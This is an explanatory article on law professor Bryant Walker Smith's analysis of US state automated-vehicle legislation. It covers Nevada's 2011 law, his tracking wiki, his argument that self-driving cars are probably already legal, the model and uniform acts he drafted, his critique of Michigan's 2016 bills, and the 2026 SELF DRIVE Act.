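# Bryant Walker Smith on US state automated driving laws

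## How did states begin to regulate automated driving, and what did Smith's wiki record?

Bryant Walker Smith is an American law professor who studies how governments regulate self-driving vehicles. He worked as a transportation engineer before his legal career and later led a program on the legal aspects of automated driving at Stanford University. He now teaches law and, by courtesy, engineering at the University of South Carolina. According to his biography at Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, he coauthored the levels of driving automation and drafted a model law on automated driving for the Uniform Law Commission, which writes statutes for states to adopt. In early 2012, while a fellow at the Center, he started a public wiki called "Automated Driving: Legislative and Regulatory Action" to track what the states were doing.

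An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can do all of the real-time driving, at least under some conditions. An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle with an ADS. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that Smith coauthored, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. The most important distinction here is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake at the same time, but a human must supervise it constantly, whereas from level 3 up the system does the driving. Most commercial services now run at level 4, according to Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a report for the District of Columbia's transportation department. A level 4 vehicle needs no human input but works only in certain areas or conditions. Many state lawmakers use the term "autonomous vehicle" instead, and their definitions differ by state.

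Buckley and colleagues write that the US federal government has traditionally regulated vehicle design and equipment, while states license drivers, and states and cities share responsibility for operation, enforcement and liability. Most of the federal role belongs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards and oversees recalls. States also register vehicles and write traffic rules, and each state's vehicle code contains both its traffic and licensing rules. An automated driving system (ADS) does not fit this division well, because it is equipment but also does the work that states have always assigned to a licensed person.

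Smith wrote in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*, a primer from the end of the Biden administration, that Congress had never passed legislation specific to automated driving, apart from some minor funding provisions. NHTSA gave its view of the states' role in a May 2013 policy statement, which the Council of State Governments' *Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2014) quotes at length. The agency considered states "well suited" to handle licensing, driver training and conditions for operation. It had "considerable concerns" about detailed state safety rules for anything beyond testing, and it recommended that states not yet allow self-driving vehicles in ordinary use on their roads. By then, Nevada, Florida and California had already passed laws anticipating such use.

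### Nevada's AB 511

Nevada was the first state to pass a law on automated driving, and Google played a large part in it. Google's prototypes had already driven more than 100,000 miles around California with a safety driver at the wheel. Pritchard (2014), in *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*, traces the Nevada law to a conversation at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2011. David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, suggested to one of the project's leaders that Google start in a small state with light regulation and leave California's rougher politics for later. Google hired him. Part of the reasoning was that if a bad crash were what first moved lawmakers to act, they might set the technology back by years.

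Assembly Bill 511 reached the Assembly's transportation committee on April 7, 2011. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record a short and friendly hearing. The bill combined two unrelated requests. A lobbyist for General Motors presented the first, a parking program for electric cars. Goldwater then presented the second, asking members to imagine summoning an empty car by phone. He argued that a state that passed laws before the technology was ready would attract engineering and manufacturing, at no burden or expense to itself. One member asked whether anybody would commit to developing the technology in Nevada, and Goldwater would not promise it. Another asked when all this would happen, and Goldwater replied that this was "an argument that billionaires have with engineers."

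Troy Dillard, deputy director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), made one request, that the bill replace its new class of driver's license with an endorsement on the ordinary license. That change and a later start date would let the DMV carry out the law without extra money. When the chair, Marilyn Dondero Loop, asked for opponents, nobody came forward. Pritchard writes that the bill moved too fast for automakers to influence it, which is a little surprising because a General Motors lobbyist was in the room for the other half of the same bill.

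Calo reported for the Center in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* that the Assembly passed AB 511 by 36 votes to 6 and the Senate by 20 to 1. Governor Brian Sandoval signed it on June 16, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

Legislators left most decisions to the DMV, which the act directed to write regulations "authorizing the operation of autonomous vehicles on highways". *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (Blackman, 2012) reprints the list of what those regulations had to contain: requirements a vehicle must meet before it goes on a highway, insurance, minimum safety standards, and provision for testing, which the DMV had to confine to specified areas. So an agency that usually handled licenses and registrations had to decide the hard question of how safe such a vehicle must be.

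The weak part of Nevada's act was its definition of an autonomous vehicle as a motor vehicle that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates "to drive itself without the active intervention of a human operator". The act defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". While the bill was still in committee, Ryan Calo, Smith's colleague at the Center, welcomed the idea of it in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* but called its definition "unclear, even circular". Driving automation comes in degrees, and the words "drive itself" don't specify how much is enough to qualify. A Lexus LS 460L, already on sale, could park itself with sensors and a computer. Calo assumed that Nevada did not mean to test and certify every one of these cars, but nothing in the text ruled it out, and the definition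 became law with this fault uncorrected.

The DMV fixed this in the draft regulation that Blackman quotes by interpreting "autonomous vehicle" to exclude parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking, lane keeping and similar aids. A vehicle with these aids counted as autonomous only if it could also do all the physical work of driving without anyone actively controlling or constantly monitoring it. That is close to the line engineers now draw between levels 2 and 3, though it came from the regulator, not the statute.

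In November 2012 Smith moderated a panel, *How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law*, which he billed as an oral history of the Nevada regulation. The panelists were the legislator Dondero Loop, two regulators, Dillard and the DMV's director Bruce Breslow, and David Estrada, the legal director of Google, which the DMV was regulating. Smith's announcement presented the story as a lesson in how the legislative and regulatory process actually works, for states that might follow Nevada.

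Much of the detail comes from Pritchard, who interviewed some of the same people. Breslow had been fascinated by driverless cars since seeing an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. The DMV's assurance to the committee held only because he shelved other projects and moved money around to avoid asking for the $200,000 needed to research and write the rules. His staff had a few months to write rules for a technology they did not know, and at first they panicked. Estrada traveled repeatedly from San Francisco to Carson City to help, and Breslow credited him with suggestions that made the rules far shorter and less onerous. Smith, who said "It wasn't always clear who was leading," described one drafting session at which automakers made suggestions and Google, not the DMV, responded to them.

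That remark is evidence of unusual access, and it can easily be read as an accusation of capture. But Smith had also praised the result. In early 2012, he wrote that the DMV's latest draft was the product of "an impressive effort" that deserved commendation. The draft could still be good despite the unusual access. The agency had no expertise and little time, so it had few other places to go for information.

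### The wiki

Smith was following state regulation of automated driving before the wiki existed. In October 2011, *Nevada Issues Draft Regs on Autonomous Driving*, a post on the widely read law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, relied on his report of the Nevada draft. In January 2012, Smith's *More State Developments on Autonomous Vehicles* described two parallel Florida bills. The House version would have expressly permitted testing and ordered a report on safe operation, while the Senate version called only for the report.

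Bills in Hawaii, Arizona and Oklahoma followed. Smith announced the wiki in a post called *Backseat Driving*, saying he would track developments state by state there and keep the blog for themes. His first theme was who legally drives an automated vehicle. Nevada's DMV was treating the person who switches the system on as the driver. By February 7, Blackman was sending readers to the wiki. That same month, Smith described it in *Autonomous Driving Bill Introduced in California (Plus Other State Developments)* as a summary of all legislative and regulatory developments. Arizona's bill had already died in a House committee, where members thought that the technology wasn't ready and that the rulemaking would be too much work for the state's transportation department.

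Much of the wiki's value came from covering bills that failed as well as laws that passed. Gosselin (2015), in *Navigating the Policy Landscape to Bring Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Your State*, consulted it in July 2015 and found four states with authorizing laws (Nevada, Florida, California and Michigan), plus the District of Columbia. Sixteen more states were considering such laws. Tennessee had instead barred its local governments from banning vehicles just because they had automated driving technology. Gosselin also found from the wiki that 18 states had rejected bills, or let them lapse, in the previous session. Most legislatures that had considered the subject had not passed a law, which a count of enacted laws alone would not have shown.

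Smith could also say how the early laws were related. Nevada's regulation, he told the Council of State Governments in February 2014, had been "the rough model" for every bill passed since. What Nevada's DMV had put in a regulation, such as safety equipment and basic requirements for test drivers, other states wrote into their statutes. They departed from the model in other respects:

- Nevada and California ordered an agency to write detailed rules. Florida and the District of Columbia did not.
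- Michigan's 2013 law covered only research and testing, with a human in the driver's seat, as NHTSA had advised. The four earlier laws all contemplated use by consumers.
- Florida and Michigan protected a vehicle's original manufacturer from liability when somebody else's modification caused a crash. A similar provision failed in California.

States seem to have copied these laws more to compete for jobs than to solve any problem on the roads. Senator Mike Kowall, who sponsored Michigan's bills, said they were meant to keep and create jobs, and that at least one auto supplier had considered moving its testing to Nevada. In California, Senator Alex Padilla told Pritchard that Nevada's law had helped persuade colleagues to pass his bill, SB 1298, in 2012.

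Smith had help with the wiki from Gabriel Weiner, who by May 2014 was maintaining it "expertly," in Smith's word. Gosselin's citation lists both as authors. The Council of State Governments took its 2014 count of states from the wiki. In 2018 NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a report from the National Academies' highway research program, listed the wiki and the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) database as two websites with overlapping information on state developments.

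It is unclear when updates to Smith's wiki stopped. The NCSL database has since become the usual reference, and the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) refers people to it in *Other state's Laws* for information on what other states have done.

*Publications*, a page on Smith's newer website, newlypossible.org, lists articles, blog posts, slides and testimony to the US Senate, along with definitions of driving automation terms and questions to ask about companies' announcements. The site's index, *All pages*, also has entries for a model state law and a model federal law on automated driving. A legislator can find out there what Smith thinks a statute should contain, but the site has no running list of which states have one.

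In 2014, while the wiki was still growing, Smith recommended it to readers in *Something Interesting in California's New Automated Vehicle Testing Rule* but cautioned that the places with a bill or a law were not necessarily those "thoughtfully and meaningfully preparing for increasingly automated motor vehicles". Arizona soon showed that a state could support automated driving without passing a law. Its bill had died in committee, but in August 2015 the governor opened the state's roads with an executive order telling agencies to take any steps necessary to support testing. Uber moved test vehicles there after leaving San Francisco in late 2016.

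### How many states have laws now

By June 2018, NCHRP counted 29 states and the District of Columbia with legislation on driving automation. *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (Route Fifty, 2024) reported that only about half of states had statutes. The counts probably differ because they included different things, rather than because the number of laws fell. The 2018 total included laws such as one in Arkansas that dealt largely with truck platooning, in which electronically linked trucks follow one another closely with humans still steering.

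States have kept passing new laws at a modest rate. In 2024 five states and the District of Columbia enacted bills on fully automated vehicles, an NCSL official told Route Fifty. Alabama, Kentucky and South Dakota allowed the vehicles to operate, California addressed safety requirements, and North Carolina brought them under its updated rules for car dealers. In 2025 legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025), which drew on the NCSL database. Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District enacted legislation that year. Much of it updated definitions, and other measures covered insurance, permits, licensing and road testing. Nevada had already revised its pioneering law with a 2017 act that clarified the legal authority of those who test or operate autonomous vehicles, as Akers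 reported in *Autonomous vehicles in Nevada roll forward*.

The District of Columbia appears in all of these counts, from 2014 to 2025. But in April 2026, Buckley and colleagues, whom the District had engaged to help develop a regulatory framework, reported that several companies were testing there and waiting for deployment to become legal.

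## Did a state need a new law before automated cars could use its roads?

Smith concluded that it is probably legal for a computer to steer, brake and accelerate a car on American roads without real-time human input, even where a state has passed no law on the subject. He made this argument in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, a report of about 100 pages that he published in November 2012 and updated as a law review article in 2014. Reporters often wrote that Nevada, Florida and California had legalized automated vehicles, which implied that the vehicles were illegal everywhere else, and a New York Times op-ed said outright that they were illegal in all 50 states. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Smith replied that "an invention is not illegal simply because it is new" and that such claims were based on assumption, not legal analysis.

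If that is right, the three states had mostly added rules to something that was already lawful. Nevada required a special registration for the vehicle and another for its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

### Looking for a prohibition

Smith started from the common law's presumption that conduct is legal unless some law forbids it. According to Electronic Design's *It's time to clarify autonomous-vehicle laws*, he took the wording "what is not prohibited, is permitted" from a court ruling, *United States v. Gourde*. Under this presumption, anyone who says that automated vehicles are illegal has to name the law they break. Smith looked for such a law in an international treaty, in NHTSA's regulations and in the vehicle codes of all fifty states.

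Smith had the most trouble with the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, an agreement on common road rules that the United States ratified in 1950. Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control" their vehicles. A treaty has the same legal rank as an act of Congress, so a state can't override it with its own law.

Smith's safer answer was that a human in a research vehicle is a driver able to control it, because that human can start it, stop it and intervene at any point. Smith (2014) relied on this reading in summarizing the article. His bolder answer was that a vehicle with nobody at the wheel is essentially under control if it drives at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human would, whether its legal driver is a human, a computer or a company. This is harder to reconcile with the text, because Article 1 defines a driver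 as "any person who drives" a vehicle, and a machine driving well doesn't prove that any person is driving. A company might count as a person, but software probably would not.

Courts may never settle this question. In his post "Backseat Driving," Smith listed several ways the Convention could come up. Somebody might argue that it overrides a state statute permitting AVs, or an injured person might cite it in a lawsuit. But a plaintiff has to show a particular harm, and US courts don't treat every ratified treaty as directly enforceable. Smith expected the treaty to have much less effect on the technology than the technology would have on how people interpret the treaty.

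Federal regulation was less of a problem. Manufacturers must certify new vehicles to NHTSA's safety standards, and Smith found nothing in the agency's rules that generally prohibited AVs or placed extra burdens on them specifically, except possibly one rule about emergency flashers. In *Select Legal Considerations for Shared Automated Driving*, Smith (2017) acknowledged that the US Department of Transportation had since identified other provisions that might conflict with particular designs.

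In the state codes he found complications but no outright ban:

- New York requires a driver to keep one hand on the steering wheel. Smith noted that the rule doesn't require the driver to steer with it. He also argued, in an interview that appears in Stanford CIS's *Are Autonomous Cars Even Legal?*, that the rule binds a "person" who operates a vehicle, and perhaps no person operates an AV.
- The District of Columbia requires "full time and attention" from drivers, and its council left that rule alone when it passed an AV law. So a user might have to watch the road even when the technology does not need it.
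- Some states set minimum following distances, which could rule out closely spaced platoons.

Rules that require drivers to be "reasonable" or "prudent" are far more common. A human driver makes such judgments while driving, and a court may review them afterward. For an automated vehicle, engineers make many of these judgments in advance. Smith could not say whether courts would require the vehicle to match a reasonable human driver or to do better.

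The word "probably" covers the risk that an official or a judge reads one of these provisions the other way. Smith conceded that this risk depends on local politics. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, he said it is a matter of "interpretation or enforcement discretion" and that a state that resists automated driving "will likely reach the opposite conclusion" from one that supports it. This is a large concession, because his argument works best in states that already want AVs, where a company needs it least. In a hostile state, the company would have a respectable case but might still lose.

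### Who drives an automated vehicle?

Much of a vehicle code consists of duties on drivers, so its effect on an AV depends on who the driver is. Smith's "Backseat Driving" says this could be nobody, the owner, an occupant, whoever switched the system on, the company providing the service, the manufacturer, or some combination of these. Electronic Design quoted a simpler view of the subject from Google cofounder Sergey Brin, who said, "Self-driving cars do not run red lights."

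California's reckless driving law applies to a "person who drives" with willful or wanton disregard for safety. If no person drives an automated car, perhaps nobody can commit the offense in one. Smith thought this question might stay open until the legislature or an agency acted, or until a police officer stopped an automated car, somebody contested the ticket and a court with statewide authority ruled on it.

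The existing legal definitions of "drive" and "operate" are not much help. Smith (2019) pointed out that Maryland's code defines "drive" as, among other things, to operate, and "operate" as to drive. A Delaware court, however, held in 1967 that "operate" is generally the broader term.

Nevada's DMV defined the legal driver in two different ways while drafting its regulation. An early draft gave the technology itself all of a driver's rights and duties when the vehicle did not require a driver, except those that by their nature could not apply. This described what happens on the road fairly well, but a computer can't pay a fine. The later draft made the operator the legal driver, and defined the operator as the person who "causes the autonomous vehicle to engage," whether or not that person is in it. This gave the police a person to ticket. Under this definition, someone who summoned an empty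 car by phone, as Google's lobbyist had invited Nevada's legislators to imagine, might legally be its driver while several blocks away.

Smith had three questions about this language. The first was what "causes" a vehicle to engage, since the draft did not distinguish among pressing a button in the car, ordering a ride and setting up a daily schedule. The second was whether the person who causes it must be a human being or could be a company. The third was whether the DMV could lawfully name a person as the driver of a vehicle that, in the words of Nevada's statute, drives itself. This last question concerned the agency's authority, since a regulation cannot contradict the statute it carries out.

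A proposed amendment in Florida used nearly the same words as Nevada's later draft. Smith asked what would happen if an automated system, rather than a person, engaged the technology. California's bill, as introduced, did not address the matter. By 2017 Smith was criticizing the approach more bluntly, writing that "somewhat arbitrarily" labeling a person as the driver when that person may be absent or unable to drive could confuse the person's other obligations and liabilities.

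### Was a special law worth having?

Special state rules for automated cars "may not be necessary and are probably looking at the wrong things regardless," Smith said in 2015 in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*. He added that the rules become more onerous once a state has a specific framework.

Smith gave examples the next year in *How Governments Can Clear the Road for Self-Driving Cars*. He wrote that Google had pushed for the laws in Nevada and California but had since resisted bills elsewhere that it considered too restrictive or onerous. Texas and Massachusetts had attracted research without any special law. Nevada required companies to register their test vehicles there even if they were already registered in another state, so the companies had to change license plates at the border.

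*How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving* (2017) lists nearly 50 strategies that Smith offered as an alternative, some of which he admitted were boring. A government could fill potholes and repaint lane markings, which would let lane-keeping systems work on more miles of road. It could require the latest safety equipment on new buses, taxis and official vehicles, which would lower the price of technologies that automated vehicles also use. Smith also suggested that governments appoint one official as the contact for automated driving, make people bear the full costs of driving and parking, and expect more of today's drivers and vehicles.

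The main legal strategy was an audit, in which a state would list every statute and regulation that might apply "adversely or ambiguously" to automated driving before deciding what to change. NCHRP's *Developing the Autonomous Vehicle Action Plan* points out that state driving laws often run to hundreds of sections, so an audit is a lot of work. Smith had attempted one for the whole country, and in *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia* (2017) he praised a Georgia bill, HB 248, as a thoughtful attempt to do the same for one state. The bill mapped existing provisions onto automated driving and made the manufacturer the sole driver of a vehicle whenever the automated system was operating it. His reservation was that the bill covered only vehicle manufacturers running fleets in specific areas, and he did not want Georgia to shut out other credible companies developing these systems.

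Texas is a useful test of Smith's position because companies such as Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had been testing there for some time before the state passed a law in 2017. Developers had still pushed for some form of regulation to clarify their legal position, according to The Drive's *Texas Enacts Regulations for Self-Driving Cars*, which suggested that the new law would reassure company lawyers. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation; Offense*, allows an AV to operate "regardless of whether a human driver is physically present" if it meets certain conditions, so a hostile official would have trouble reading it as a ban.

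That seems to me a real benefit, and it grows with the size of the investment.

Knowing that automated driving is "probably" legal may be enough for a researcher with a safety driver at the wheel, but a company planning a driverless service has much more to lose. Smith wrote in 2017 that a lack of authoritative interpretation leaves room for innovation, but that legal assumptions "could be upended long after decisions have been made" in reliance on them. Express permission doesn't settle every question either. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *How Does Texas Law Change the Legal Landscape for Automated Vehicles* found that several legal ambiguities remained after the state's 2017 act.

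Hubbard and Starger (2025), in *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles*, are less willing to rely on old codes. They argue that most states have done nothing on their own to prepare for AVs, while a minority have passed inconsistent reforms. They want federal authorities to develop best practices with the states and pay the states to adopt them, as happened with commercial driver's licenses. Smith would agree that the codes need work. His 2012 study included draft language for states that wanted to clarify their law, and he objected mostly to special permits and procedures.

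### Making a company the driver

Smith thought a state could rewrite its whole vehicle code to fit both human and automated driving, write a separate code for automated vehicles, or keep the existing code and add definitions and rules of interpretation that connect it to automated driving. His own drafts all take the third approach. The 2012 draft expanded "driver" to include the developer of the automated driving system, then added rules to deal with the many absurdities this produced. He later called its language "far too convoluted."

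The *Model State Automated Driving Law* (2017), Smith's next attempt, was closer to Nevada's early draft. It made the ADS the exclusive driver but held an "automated driving provider" liable as a driver would be. The provider is whoever vouches for the vehicle's safety when the owner registers it. It must state that "clear and convincing evidence" supports its belief that the vehicle is reasonably safe, and it must carry insurance that pays injured people regardless of fault. Smith thought AVs were probably legal already, but to make sure, he included express permission for automated driving and a legislative finding that it is consistent with the Geneva Convention. A state legislature can't decide what a federal treaty means, but such a finding might carry some weight with a court.

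The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), which Smith drafted, covers deployment but not testing. It drops the idea of the ADS as driver and makes the provider the exclusive driver and operator whenever the system is driving. According to the official comment, AVs will be driven "not by individuals or even computers but by companies."

Companies volunteer to become providers. To qualify, a company must have played a substantial part in developing an ADS, have submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, or be registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. It declares to the state, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its vehicles can follow the rules of the road. The state may investigate these claims and can withdraw its recognition at any time. The provider then designates the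 vehicles it will answer for, and their owners may register them only after that. An automaker could therefore be the legal driver of cars it has sold to thousands of private buyers.

The provider must take reasonable steps to comply with traffic law, and it is responsible for any violation that happens anyway. It does not break the law merely by deploying a car that can cross a double yellow line for safety, but it should get the ticket if the car speeds. A passenger on a fully automated trip needs no license, even in the driver's seat.

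The Act is stricter than the presumption of legality Smith described in 2012, under which an AV is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. Under the Act, an AV that no provider will vouch for cannot be registered or used on public roads, even if it complied with the old law. Buyers carry some risk because a vehicle loses its provider if the company dissolves. Smith's 2017 model required a bond or deposit of at least $10,000 per vehicle to compensate owners if the state revoked a registration, but the Act has no equivalent.

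The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Act "a very positive step" in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* but advised states not to adopt it until the Commission had fixed two significant problems. In Washington State, Representatives Hudgins and Kloba sponsored it at the Commission's request, according to the state House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis, HB 2470*. The Washington State Autonomous Vehicle Work Group commented in November 2020 that the Act's general framework was good but lacked details that matter for safety. It also called the need to regulate deployment "not urgent," which is close to what Smith had been telling states for years. It is unclear whether any state has enacted the Act.

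Smith would still treat the companies behind automated vehicles (AVs) as the drivers. In February 2026, answering senators' written questions after a hearing, he wrote in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026) that AVs "are operated by the companies that develop and deploy them." A company acts through its machines, including the automated driving system (ADS), and through its people, including the remote assistants who communicate with vehicles and passengers.

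The remote assistants matter because the 2019 Act does not cover remote driving. In Ottawa, Smith had described an AV that reaches a crash and stops in its lane until someone at a monitoring center sketches a path around the crash, which the AV then follows using its own sensors. He quizzed the audience on whether there was a remote driver. In his 2026 view, the company is driving throughout, whichever of its agents chose the path.

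## What did Smith find wrong with the wording of bills in Michigan and Congress?

Michigan's legislature gave several answers to the question of who drives an AV. In September 2016, four bills on automated driving, SB 995 to 998, had come out of committee in the state Senate. Two more, SB 927 and 928, on interference with vehicle electronics, were close behind. In a blog post for Stanford CIS, Smith called the package "a mixed bag" and "in desperate need of clarification."

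Smith most liked the repeal of Michigan's ban on automated driving for anything other than research and testing. He had found no state law against automated driving in 2012, but Michigan passed the ban in 2013. Three years later he considered it an anachronism, and it was frustrating the officials who were trying to attract developers to the state. Repeal alone would have returned Michigan to what he called "flexible ambiguity." SB 995 probably went further, because one sentence in it expressly allowed people to operate automated vehicles on the state's roads.

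Smith also approved of two smaller changes. Michigan required many heavier vehicles to stay 500 feet apart outside cities, which made platoons impossible, and SB 995 exempted platoons from that rule. The bill also took key definitions from SAE J3016, so that lawyers and engineers would mean roughly the same thing by the same words.

### Who could run a driverless taxi service?

Michigan's SB 995 and 996 expressly permitted "on-demand automated motor vehicle networks," roughly, robotaxi services that passengers order through an app. In the original draft, only a recognized motor vehicle manufacturer could take part, so General Motors could run such a network but Google and Uber could not. The draft did not bar Google and Uber from offering driverless taxis outside a network, but they would have had to do so without express permission. Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with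 autonomous vehicle testing* that this version read as if it had been "written by or for an auto manufacturer."

A revision added a second kind of network, in which a manufacturer only had to supply or control the vehicles. The first kind, with a manufacturer as the sole participant, kept the name "SAVE project." Smith found that the new text supported several readings, some of them incompatible. They would have had very different results for General Motors and Google:

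| Possible meaning of the bills | General Motors | Google |
|---|---|---|
| AVs are legal only for research and in these networks | Could run taxis with its own cars | Could test, but could carry the public only in a manufacturer's cars |
| AVs are legal generally, and networks face extra restrictions | Its service would count as a network and face the restrictions | Could use cars of its own and avoid the restrictions |
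| Any company may run driverless taxis | Could do so even if an unrelated law would otherwise stop a manufacturer | Could do so |
| A taxi company must work with a manufacturer or buy its production cars | Would need no partner | Would need a partner, or would have to modify cars it bought, which SB 927 might make a crime |
| Cities may tax and regulate only the services that involve no manufacturer | Would be free of city taxes and rules | Would face them unless it worked with a manufacturer |

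The wording might also have barred a manufacturer from bringing partners into a SAVE project, which would have prevented General Motors from sharing one with a ride-hailing company.

Two of the bill's definitions were circular. It defined a network as an app that connected passengers to vehicles in a "participating fleet," and a participating fleet as vehicles operating in a network. A lawyer therefore couldn't use these definitions to determine whether Google's app was a network.

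### Who would get the ticket?

Michigan law already defined "operate" to include causing an automated vehicle to move in automatic mode. This definition was close to Nevada's and had the same problem with absent operators. The 2016 bills kept it but used the word in ways that did not fit it. Under SB 995, a person could "operate" a whole platoon by filing a plan with the state, although each truck in the platoon also had an operator. The testing rules gave duties to the person operating the vehicle and to the person monitoring it, who by definition were the same person. Smith told his readers to read a few times the exception to the ban on using a phone while driving, which applied to somebody who used the phone to operate an automated vehicle while "operating the automated motor vehicle without a human operator."

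Smith called the bill's treatment of drivers and operators "collectively, a mess." By his count, they could include a company running a taxi service, an engineer who starts a vehicle, a company that files a platoon plan and the ADS itself. They could also include passengers, because the bill exempted passengers in these taxi networks from the phone ban, and they would need an exemption only if the law might otherwise treat them as operating the car.

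The confusion matters because many of a driver's duties can't apply to everything on this list. A licensing rule makes sense only for a human, and a criminal penalty makes no sense for an ADS, which is not a legal person. NHTSA had suggested that a self-driving system could be the "driver" under its federal safety standards. Smith thought reporters had made too much of this, because those standards do not treat the driver as a legal entity, whereas a state vehicle code must.

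SB 995 tried to settle the matter with a two-part deeming clause. When engaged, the ADS "shall be considered the driver or operator" for deciding whether the vehicle had conformed to traffic law. The bill also deemed the system "to satisfy electronically all physical acts required by a driver or operator."

Suppose an empty robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus but hits nobody. Under the first part of the clause, the ADS is the driver when a court decides whether the car broke the law, but the clause does not identify who is liable for the violation. A police officer might try to ticket the taxi company, or the engineer who switched the system on that morning and so arguably "operated" the car under the older definition. SB 996 required a manufacturer to assume liability for incidents in which its ADS was at fault. But that rule covered only SAVE projects and was subject to the state's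 insurance code, so it probably would not apply to a traffic ticket without a crash.

Under the second part, there may have been no violation. Smith guessed that the drafters wanted to protect a system that achieves the same result as a human driver by different means. But their words most naturally mean that an ADS satisfies every requirement for physical action, even if it does not achieve an equivalent result. If stopping for a school bus is a physical act that the law requires of a driver, then the law treats the robotaxi as having stopped. A court would probably reject this conclusion, but it would have to work around the text to do so.

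Smith wanted the legislature, or an agency with its authority, to specify who is and isn't a driver and how the existing code applies. His 2012 draft attempted this, and he considered the draft "far more systematic" than Michigan's bills but still far from perfect.

### Life in prison for altering a car

Smith found SB 927 alarming. It prohibited anyone from intentionally accessing a vehicle's electronic systems to "destroy, damage, impair, alter, or gain unauthorized control of the motor vehicle," with a maximum penalty of life in prison. He hoped the sponsors meant only to stop malicious interference, but the text covered much more.

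The word "unauthorized" applies only to gaining control, so the wording still covers someone who alters a car with the owner's permission. On a literal reading, a repair shop could commit a felony by connecting a computer to a customer's car and changing a setting, and so could a safety researcher who deliberately impaired a test car's brakes to find a weakness. Smith's list of possible criminals also included manufacturers that send software updates, owners who accept them, owners who install new stereos, and startups that add automated driving to production cars. Some automakers made this worse by claiming that they still owned the software in cars they had sold, so an owner's permission might offer little protection.

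SB 928, which added the offense to the code of criminal procedure, described it differently, as accessing a vehicle's systems to obtain data or control. A mechanic obtains data in an ordinary diagnostic check. Smith proposed limiting both bills to people who act in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of others. That would exclude the mechanic and nearly all researchers but still cover someone who disables a stranger's brakes on the highway.

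### What Michigan enacted

SB 995 to 998 became Public Acts 332 to 335 of 2016, and the main provisions took effect on December 9. SB 927 and 928 are not among those acts, and it is unclear what became of them.

The 2013 ban is gone, but most of the faults Smith identified remain in the enacted texts, as described in the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff. These include the deeming clause, the circular definitions and the strange exception for phones. Each commercial truck in a platoon must have a licensed driver behind the wheel, although on one of Smith's readings the same truck could travel alone with nobody supervising it. Legislators fixed one smaller problem. Smith had objected that developers would need to prove they had insurance before even "beginning research," and the final law requires this only for research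 or testing on public roads.

The final definition of "motor vehicle manufacturer" also gives technology companies a way into the SAVE projects. A company qualifies if it has made automated vehicles in the United States that meet federal safety standards, has driven them at least a million miles on public roads with a test driver, and has $10 million in insurance or an equivalent. Google could plausibly meet the last two conditions. The first would be harder, because it is unclear whether a company that installs its system in another company's cars has manufactured them. Cities could not tax or regulate on-demand networks until the end of 2022, so whether a service counted as one still mattered.

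Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country* that the Michigan laws were "still a mess" and that the language was "so unclear that I can't even say what it actually does." He suspected in Stanford CIS's *Michigan Just Embraced the Driverless Future* that they were an effort "to implement a specific regime for a specific company." He also found this exciting, because an automaker spending money on a legal framework for driverless taxis was probably close to running some.

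According to the Michigan Legislature analysis, supporters argued mainly that other states and countries had more up-to-date laws and were luring away Michigan's engineers. The state had a lot to lose, since General Motors employed 53,000 people there and Ford 47,000. They also expected automated driving to prevent crashes caused by human error and to help older people who could no longer drive. Opponents wanted a professional driver in every test vehicle, ready to override the system.

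The supporters had good reasons to open the roads to AVs, but Michigan could have done most of that by repealing the ban and adding one sentence of express permission. Nothing in their case explains why the state needed a special category of taxi service for manufacturers. The best defense of the extra provisions is that a company about to invest heavily wanted explicit permission for its own business model, though such permission is less useful if a lawyer can't tell what it allows.

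### The SELF DRIVE Act

Smith still saw advantages in letting each state set its own rules. "We don't have the best solution yet," he said after the Michigan laws passed, and he thought states could learn from one another's experiments. Nearly ten years later, Congress was considering whether to restrict those experiments. Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026, and Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, the next day.

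As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case" before selling an AV. A safety case is a set of claims, backed by arguments and evidence, that the ADS will not present an unreasonable risk. A state could not then prohibit a manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce, and it could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to the state. Those reports would go to a federal repository, where state agencies could get the information.

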